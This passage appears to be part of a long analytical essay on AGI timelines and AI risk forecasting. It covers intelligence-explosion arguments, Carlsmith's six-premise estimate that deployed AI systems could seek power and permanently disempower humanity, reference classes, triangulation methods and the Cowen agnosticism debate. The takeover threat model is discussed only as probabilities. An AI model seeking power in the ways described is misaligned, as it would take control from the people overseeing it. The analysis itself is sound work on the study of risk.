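Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also lets recalcitrance fall as the system improves, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half the effort for the next unit of improvement. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

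Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, starting with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means having a low prior, so he still has to show that this claim should have one. His best support is that rapid growth often slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model that extended the curve predicted an infinite population by 2026.

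His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers had to raise their research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

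That does not show that an explosion would fail, however, because AI would also add to the research effort. Suppose that

growth rate = R / Iᵇ

where R is research effort, I is the level of technology already reached, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Doubling every two years for 43 years is about a 3-million-fold increase, and since this took 18 times the effort, b comes out at roughly 0.2. If the chips had done the research themselves, with R rising in proportion to I, growth would have sped up. Under this formula, harder ideas slow things down only if b is above 1 or if better machines add much less research effort than their improvement suggests.

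Thorstad thinks intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

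However, whether progress is linear depends on the units. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains Elo at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. Ten months after his paper came out, METR published one, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, though he could reasonably deny that it measures intelligence.

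His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations, for example, will not suddenly become thousands of times faster. This is a strong argument against growth towards infinity but a much weaker one against a forecast of rapid change, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into a year.

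The fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. Thorstad concedes that engineers sometimes find a way around such limits, but expects growth to slow while they look for one. He doesn't estimate how far AI could improve before growth slows.

Together, these five reasons make a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months look unlikely. They have little bearing on when AGI will arrive, because Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Someone could accept all five and still expect the automated coder in 2028.

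### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

A catastrophe does not require an intelligence explosion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a slower route in six premises about the period up to 2070, and gives each premise a credence assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
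| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

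The product is about 5%, although four of the six credences are above one half. Arguments with many steps appeal to sceptics because each added requirement can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged. A detailed story of catastrophe must therefore be less likely than most of its parts.

Carlsmith drew the opposite lesson and called the risk disturbingly substantive. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five credences by about 15% (from 65% to 75%, for example, and from 40% to 46%) is enough to double the product to just over 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his results ranged from about 1% to 40%.

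The multiplication is valid only if each credence takes the earlier steps as given, and Carlsmith warns that people find this hard. For example, a story might have three steps and take place in one of two equally likely worlds. In one world AI is hard to control and each step has a 90% chance. In the other it is easy to control and each step has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world this is and judges each step separately will give each one 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, the average of 72.9% and 0.1%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%.

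Carlsmith also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who calls one version of this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any single step more than about 90%, so anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%. Splitting can make good outcomes look improbable too. If humanity stays in control only when developers solve the technical problem, careless companies adopt the solution, governments enforce it and nobody later abandons it, then giving each step 80% yields only a 41% chance of success.

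In principle, the number of steps shouldn't matter, because correct conditional probabilities multiply to the same total however many steps the argument is divided into. Carlsmith tested himself by compressing the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't think this rules out bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that a short argument can hide requirements, and that some events do need many things to go wrong.

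Multiplying the six credences also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He doesn't count cases where AI gives the wrong people power. If his credences are right, the 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from AI.

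Carlsmith's 65% credence that people would be able to build such systems by 2070 now looks too low. If someone treats this first premise as certain because of the progress since he wrote, the other five give 7.9%. Thorstad objects most to the fifth premise. He argues that hacking, money and weapons could do enormous harm, but that Carlsmith has not shown in enough detail how AI systems would use them to take power from everyone permanently.

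### What to compare AI with

Carlsmith has a more general doubt about his own argument because he senses that visions of the future "of this type" usually turn out wrong, though he can't say what the type is. Sceptics who start from a base rate have the same difficulty when they choose a reference class.

Alexander illustrates this with two reference classes. No invention has killed humanity, so history is reassuring if AI is another major invention. It is alarming if AI is a more intelligent successor species, because the successors in the human line replaced the species before them.

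Laplace's rule of succession turns such records into probabilities. If something has happened in k of n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose there have been a hundred major inventions and none killed everyone. The chance that the next one will is then 1/102, or about 1%. If there have been a dozen successor species and all of them replaced their predecessors, the chance that the next one will is 13/14, or about 93%. Someone who is 95% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and gives 5% to its belonging with the successor species, gets a combined probability of 5.6%, close to Carlsmith's first estimate. Most of that comes from the 5% weight, and neither count of past cases helps to decide whether that weight is right.

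Choosing that weight requires arguing about how AI resembles each class. Carlsmith finds the comparison with species suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, which counts against the common claim that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

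*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a precedent for AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that too. By the post's interpretation, Narayanan expects something like AGI within a few decades. If that is right, his forecast is less ordinary than its name suggests, and much of the dispute is about when such AI will arrive.

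The AI Futures Project draws a lesson from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a catastrophe, while "base-raters" reasoned that most of the world rarely changes quickly. The growthers were right. The project concedes that many other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it asks only that people not treat uncertainty as safety. The case shows that a low base rate can be dangerously reassuring, but not how often growthers are right. The growthers also knew how a virus spreads from person to person, whereas nobody understands nearly as well how better AI models could lead to catastrophe.

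Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's spread to that of electricity, but they deny that AI risk has any useful reference class. These positions are consistent, because history has many examples of technologies spreading and none of a technology killing everyone. The comparison is therefore a guide only to how fast organisations will adopt AI, and it provides very little information about the chance of a catastrophe.

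### Adoption and automation in 2026

American firms are adopting AI at a pace that fits the slower forecast. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau survey question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will take almost ten years to reach 80%. If it follows an S-curve, as adoption of new technologies often does, it will take about seven years, and roughly four in ten firms will still not use AI at the end of 2030.

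The survey may make adoption look slower than it is by missing employees who use chatbots without telling their employers, a pattern the AI Futures Project describes. It also overstates how deep adoption is, because it counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has reorganised around it.

The change looks much faster inside an AI company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. A rise of about 25 percentage points in six months is hard to reconcile with the gradual increase in automation that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But Anthropic designed the measure and used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

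Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times. If METR is right that AI explains most of the speed-up, Claude must also be helping considerably with the work that people still lead.

Both camps can explain fast automation at Anthropic alongside slow adoption elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects a few companies to pull ahead of everyone else before AI transforms the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to improve faster than organisations can use them. The figures for 2026 are about equally likely under either view, so people who started on opposite sides have little reason to move closer together.

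## The case for trusting forecasts on which different sources agree

People who rely on triangulation compare the dates that different methods give and trust the answer the methods share. They don't have to decide whether it is simpler to forecast that a trend will continue or that AI will be an ordinary technology. Scientists often reason this way about things they cannot observe directly. The best-known example is the argument that convinced physicists and chemists that atoms exist.

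### How Perrin counted molecules

By the start of the twentieth century, scientists had argued for nearly a hundred years about whether atoms existed, and no instrument could show one. The French physicist Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole of a substance (about 18 grams of water, for example).

One of his methods used microscopic grains of resin suspended in water. Water molecules constantly knock the grains about, which is known as Brownian motion, so the grains don't all settle on the bottom. They thin out with height, as air does up a mountain:

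n = n₀ × exp(−Nmgh / RT)

Here n₀ is the number of grains in the bottom layer, n is the number at height h, and N is Avogadro's number. The mass m is the mass of one grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he counted the grains at different heights and solved for N. He also measured how far the grains drift and how far they rotate in a given time. Those results depend on the viscosity of the water, which does not appear in the formula above.

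Perrin's 1908 measurements put Avogadro's number at about 6.7 × 10²³, some 11% above the modern value, whereas an 1865 estimate had been about twelve times too high. But according to a tribute by the Académie des sciences, Perrin thought only agreement between different methods could provide the crucial proof. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, counts thirteen determinations of the number in Perrin's argument, including three of Perrin's own. Others started from phenomena as different as radioactive decay and the blue of the sky.

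If molecules did not exist, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for all these methods to give nearly the same number. Suppose each method were then equally likely to give any of ten orders of magnitude. The chance of all thirteen agreeing would be one in a trillion. If each method could only give a yes or no, the chance would be one in 4,096. So agreement on a precise number is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer.

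Coko thinks philosophers who cite Perrin often leave out the details that made his argument work. The values agreed closely, the methods rested on different theories, and some were very reliable by themselves. When a result disagreed with the others, Perrin could also explain why.

Philosophers still dispute how much the agreement itself contributed. Robert Hudson argues that Perrin had one very reliable method, based on height, and used it to check the others. If Hudson is right, Perrin's case is less helpful to AGI forecasters. None of their methods has correctly predicted the arrival of AGI, so they have no comparably reliable method to check the others against.

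### When agreement counts as evidence

AI forecasters have far weaker evidence than Perrin had, but several weak sources together can justify much more confidence than one. If the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, one source with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 25%. Three such sources raise it to 75%, or odds of 27 to 9, provided their errors are independent.

Epidemiologists have thought carefully about when they can reasonably assume independence, because they often can't run the experiment that would settle a question, such as randomly assigning people to smoke for thirty years. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out minimum criteria for using triangulation to find the causes of disease. Researchers should compare at least two approaches whose main biases are different and unrelated. The approaches have to address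 the same underlying question, and researchers should allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed to the suspected cause. They should also state each approach's main biases and, where they can, whether those biases push the result up or down.

Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions. If a method that tends to overestimate an effect and one that tends to underestimate it give the same result, bias is unlikely to be the reason. Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because they all contain the same errors in the data.

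In one of their examples, researchers compared 25 drug trials, 61 studies that followed people over time, and genetic studies of people whose genes raise or lower their blood pressure from birth. All three approaches found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the effect was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. Bias would probably have produced the opposite order, because the main biases in the trials and the follow-up studies exaggerate the effect, and the genetic studies seemed to have little bias.

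The better explanation was that the approaches measured slightly different things because they covered different lengths of time. The trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the follow-up studies 13.2 years, while the genetic studies covered people's whole lives, about 55 years. The researchers knew these durations, so they could correct for the differences, and the results were then broadly consistent.

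*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the approaches in advance so that they complement one another. Someone who chooses sources after seeing their results can easily assemble a set that agrees.

### The sources behind AI forecasts

Forecasters draw on about six kinds of source. Compute-based models estimate how much computing power developers would need to train a sufficiently capable AI, and when they will have it. An older version of this method based the requirement on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Modellers now usually work with *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

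Capability trends, such as METR's time horizon, extrapolate from measured performance. Surveys collect the opinions of AI researchers, and forecasting platforms collect probabilities from people whose predictions on other questions can later be scored.

Growth economists study what happens to output when machines can replace workers, including researchers. In one simple model, growth depends on research effort and on how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it cannot be used on its own to predict dates. Company revenue measures how much customers are willing to pay for AI, which gives some idea of how useful it is outside tests.

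| Source | What it measures | Where it stands in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-based model (AI Futures Project) | Effective compute, compared with an estimate of what the event requires | 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, using one author's estimates | Automated coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Capability trend (METR) | Length of software tasks that AI can do | Early 2027 to early 2028, if the doubling time holds | AI completes month-long software tasks half the time |
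| Company revenue (AI Futures Project) | Annualised revenue of the leading AI developer | Tenfold yearly growth at Anthropic for several years | Automated coder |
| Researcher survey (AI Impacts) | Opinions of published AI researchers | 50% by 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Researcher survey (AI Impacts) | The same | 50% by 2098 | Automation of every occupation |
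| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Judgement of AI experts | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Judgement of people with good forecasting records | Median 2047, under the same condition | The same |
| Growth economics | How automation affects output | A condition for faster growth, without a date | Accelerating economic growth |

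The rows do not all describe the same event, so their dates cannot directly confirm or contradict one another. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by using several kinds of evidence to date a single event.

### Three estimates of the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. In August 2026 the project described two large weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend in time horizons will steepen, and small differences in that assumption can move the forecast date a lot. So the project added estimates based on coding uplift and on revenue.

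Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at companies building AGI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months left = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

where D is the doubling time in months, U is the uplift today and U* is the uplift at which a company would have an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 5 months, 2 and 20. The quantity therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

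Today's uplift is hard to measure, and the available estimates are biased in opposite directions. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, which the AI Futures Project suspects is too high. According to Epoch AI, estimates based on time saved also come out too high because engineers use AI to write some code they would never have bothered to write without it.

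If these estimates had agreed despite their opposite biases, the shared figure would have been very credible by Lawlor and colleagues' reasoning. Because the estimates disagree, they are more useful as rough limits. An uplift of 1.04 would move Kokotajlo's date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027.

The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 with one model and at 4 with another seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the lower figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the higher one was a geometric mean from a different survey. The project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later model was unusually strong for its release date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought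 growth was slower.

The project first relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow, so their median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder. Companies can also raise revenue by using more of their computing power to serve customers, so revenue measures ability only indirectly.

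All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and he takes the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is also more convincing because the AI Futures Project had named uplift and revenue as alternatives to METR's trend in an April discussion of its forecasts, before it found that they agreed.

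But the agreement is weaker evidence than Perrin's. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share a model of how effective compute will grow. The project admits that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling his own. Counting the three estimates as a single source with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a 10% probability to 25%, instead of 75%.

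Kokotajlo also checks his forecast separately against *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario that the project published in 2025. Its authors think events have moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this check.

His co-authors were less impressed by the agreement. Brendan Halstead thought the combined model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He had done this before. An older model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, while his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

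In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI still differed by about as much as before. The gap remained even though the two had discussed the same evidence for years and the new methods had agreed with each other.

### Alexander's dates

Scott Alexander reaches his forecast less formally. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he assumes no catastrophe, such as nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research.

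He thinks AI already has enough raw intelligence for most of this work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it lacks the ability to act independently, keep track of its situation and avoid making things up. METR's graph, other benchmarks, experiments and intuitive arguments suggest to him that AI will reach human level near the early end of his range. Situational awareness and similar qualities are harder to measure, but he feels they are improving about as fast.

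Alexander then considers how this could be wrong. Self-improving AI could bring AGI sooner. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay it, as could AI being unable to learn continuously on the job. He gives some probability to dates after 2045 because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and because Narayanan and Kapoor, whom he considers smart, think a late date is possible.

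This is a sensible way to form an opinion, but it is hard to check as triangulation. Perrin's readers could compare thirteen numbers, but Alexander gives only his overall conclusion, so readers cannot see what date each benchmark or experiment would give by itself, or how closely those dates agree. He also writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to Lifland's later dates in particular, so treating his forecast as further support for the project's would count much of the same evidence twice.

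His definition also caused confusion. One reader thought that a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 meant a 25% chance of employment in knowledge work collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet against it. But Alexander was forecasting when AI *could* do these jobs. He gives a separate 25% chance that AI will be doing half of them within three years of that point. Another reader, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, multiplied the two and got 1/16, or about 6%, for AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2030. (This assumes that an early arrival doesn't make adoption faster or slower.)

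Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also gives a probability of 6%, but for what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" arriving by early 2027. This does not directly contradict Alexander's 25%, because the two figures have different deadlines and different standards for what the AI must be able to do.

### What the sources agree on

The general forecasts in the table agree that AGI is more likely than not this century. This agreement is some evidence, especially against the view that human-level AI is impossible. However, "this century" covers more than seventy years, so sources could be wrong in quite different ways and still agree on it. Their agreement is much closer to agreement on a yes-or-no question than to thirteen methods all giving 6 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number.

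The sources disagree about which decade. Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034. The expert panel's median answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, because the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. The difference is still large by mid-century, with Alexander at 75% by 2045 and the panel at 40% by 2050.

Some of this gap comes from different definitions, as it did in the blood pressure studies. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* objects that company leaders expect AGI far sooner than independent experts do, and cites a survey with a median of 2116 for the automation of *all* human jobs. A company could build an AI that many people would call AGI long before all jobs were automated, so the survey and the company leaders could both be right.

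Epidemiologists could correct for the length of their studies because they had measured it. Nobody has measured how long it would take to get from an automated coder to AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead adjusts for this gap in his simulations by giving equal weight to four possible upper limits on its length (two years, five years, ten years and no limit). In a quarter of the simulations, he also sets a minimum of six months. Any comparison between the project's forecasts and the expert panel's depends heavily on choices like these.

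Biases could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Company leaders benefit when investors believe that AGI is close, so they probably give dates that are too early, while the expert panel's forecasts of software progress have recently been too cautious. If both groups had given the same decade for the same event, their agreement would have been strong evidence, because their biases run in opposite directions. Instead, their forecasts differ in the way we would expect from those biases. The true date could lie between the two, but nobody knows how large either bias is, so the comparison gives little help in choosing a decade.

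## The case for agnosticism, and the charge that it hides a forecast

Some people conclude from disagreement on this scale that nobody knows. The journalist Derek Thompson, who has discussed the future of AI with economists, investors and executives at leading AI companies, writes that their collective view can be summed up as "nobody knows anything" (quoted in Sloan, *Nobody knows anything*, 2026).

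The economist Tyler Cowen defends a broad agnosticism, arguing that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower claim that estimates of extinction risk are too poorly founded to guide governments. Critics suspect that both positions depend on an unstated belief that the risk is low.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen made his case in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He writes that most living Americans have known relative safety and no radical technological change, so they are badly prepared to imagine what AI will do. He compares AI to the printing press, which enabled the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks nobody at the time had any real idea of what was coming, and that the same was true of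 fire and fossil fuels. He argues that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but not the medium- or long-term ones.

He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction caused by AI, is pretty unlikely. He still supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

Cowen also thinks that discussing the future at length makes people too pessimistic. A story in which AI destroys the world is short and easy to follow, whereas a story in which people adapt has to explain how everything would work together. This is a good reason to discount stories of destruction. Suppose people would come up with a persuasive one 95% of the time if AI were dangerous, and 90% of the time if it were safe. Hearing one would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which would raise a credence of 20% to 21%. But discounting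 the stories only returns people to the credence they had before they heard them, which could have been high or low.

Ben Garfinkel observed in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give such a threat a probability of about 10% on first hearing of it. So some people raise their estimates when they know little, while Cowen treats ignorance as a reason not to be very impressed by the danger.

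Zvi Mowshowitz answered Cowen point by point in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He denies that his worry depends on a specific scenario. He thinks systems that are smarter and faster than people, and easy to copy, will take control of the future by default, and that most versions of that future are bad. He also thinks people could have made broad predictions about earlier technologies, such as that fire would lead humans to dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. Such predictions are easy to write in hindsight, and the only ancient evidence he cites is the myth of Prometheus, which people told long after they had mastered fire.

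A reader of Mowshowitz's post gives a better example. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down even if they can't predict the long-term effects of nuclear power. Cowen's historical cases are about how societies change over generations, so they are weak evidence about whether people can foresee a dangerous failure in a particular kind of machine. But engineers can foresee a meltdown because they have a good theory of reactors, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

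### What a risk estimate would need

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal skill.

Car insurers estimate risk from records of many similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every substitute forecasters have proposed is too different from it to use.

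Asteroid experts combine past cases with theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a very large one should occur. They use nuclear test data to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and make agriculture collapse. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either.

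Forecasters who have neither kind of support have to guess. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

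That leaves skill. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't help, because the usual scoring rules barely notice when someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit matters on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly there. With ε for the 1% floor, the better forecaster's average advantage is roughly ε² under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Chance differences in the average score after N questions are about √(0.1/N). For the advantage to stand out,

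N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions

Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration, but that conclusion depends on how they set up the test. Their two forecasters answer different questions, and most of those questions are about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, the better forecaster would very probably have the better score after one or two thousand questions. So organisers could test for this bias. But they still could not tell whether someone who judges other rare events well also judges AI well, which is the more serious objection.

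Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they think forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects can help governments. They object to using extinction estimates to justify policy, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to be able to explain to them why the risk is high enough to justify the restriction.

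*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable and usefully complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Accountability is a good reason to collect forecasts of AI progress, which people can score within a few years, but a much weaker reason to rely on a probability of extinction.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

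Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander thinks people made the same mistake about timing when they assumed powerful AI was far away because they had no idea when it would arrive. AI then moved faster than most of them expected. He says he cannot find a strong version of Cowen's argument, but he offers three guesses at what it might be.

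Cowen might mean that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should keep our estimate of the risk very low until someone gives a strong argument for raising it. He came close to this in May 2023, when he argued on EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No starship has ever killed anyone, but that would not reassure us. Anyone who relies on a low base rate needs to argue that it is the right one for the new case, and Alexander says Cowen doesn't. Humanity's record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because any species able to check its record will find that it has survived so far, however much danger it was in.

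Alternatively, Cowen might be counting scenarios. If there are a hundred possible futures and humanity dies in one of them, the risk would be 1%. Alexander lists ways the starship's visit could end: the aliens want to study us, or buy uranium, or convert us to their religion, and so on until the last, in which they kill everyone. Anyone can make the risk as low as they like by adding harmless endings to the list. The calculation is valid only if the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, and nobody has made sure that they are.

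Even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, the total risk need not be low. If each of a hundred scenarios has a 1% chance and 30 of them end in extinction, the risk is 30%. Mowshowitz adds that an agnostic who counted possible arrangements of matter instead of scenarios would expect disaster, because most arrangements contain nothing that people value.

Alexander's last guess is that Cowen assigns zero probability to anything unproven. As an example of this rule, he says that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors found no study of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could. They had no evidence that it couldn't, either, and it turned out to spread between people. He argues that when nobody can prove a claim or its opposite, we have to make a best guess.

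These objections succeed against anyone who infers a low estimate from ignorance, but not against an agnostic who assigns no probability and draws no conclusion about safety. They also don't address part of Cowen's case for going ahead with AI, because Alexander quotes the conclusion that "we should take the plunge" but omits most of the argument for it.

### Whether going ahead requires a low estimate

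Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that people will face radical uncertainty even without AI, because American dominance and slow technological change are both going to end anyway. He thinks AI at least offers large benefits and might help with other threats. He also argues that China will build AI first if America waits, and that an international agreement is not realistic.

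A simple comparison makes it clear what this argument needs. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if America goes ahead, q the risk if it slows down, L the loss in a catastrophe, and B the benefit of having AI sooner. Going ahead is better when

(p − q) × L < B

So p does not have to be low. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Cowen, gives an example with numbers he doesn't endorse, in which the risk is 50% if America builds AGI quickly and 75% if China builds it. Building it quickly would then be terrifying but would still reduce the risk by 25 percentage points.

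Cowen can therefore reach his conclusion without a hidden low estimate of the risk. But he needs p − q to be small or negative, so he has to predict that rivals will continue, that governments will fail to agree, and that extra time will not make AI much safer. He thinks nobody is good at predicting the medium-term course of a radical technology, and these are predictions of that kind. If he were agnostic about them too, he could not tell whether slowing down would help. His March 2026 article for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, still relied on rivals not slowing down.

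Cowen also makes predictions more openly. In the 2023 post he already expected the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has never been convinced that AI will "rise up and destroy the world". Fortune (2026) reported that, at a conference in May 2026, he predicted AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. According to a summary of the same talk on New Savanna (2026), he expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to 2.5% a year because of human bottlenecks. At 2.5%, an economy doubles in 28 years instead of 35, so this forecast belongs with those that treat AI as an ordinary technology.

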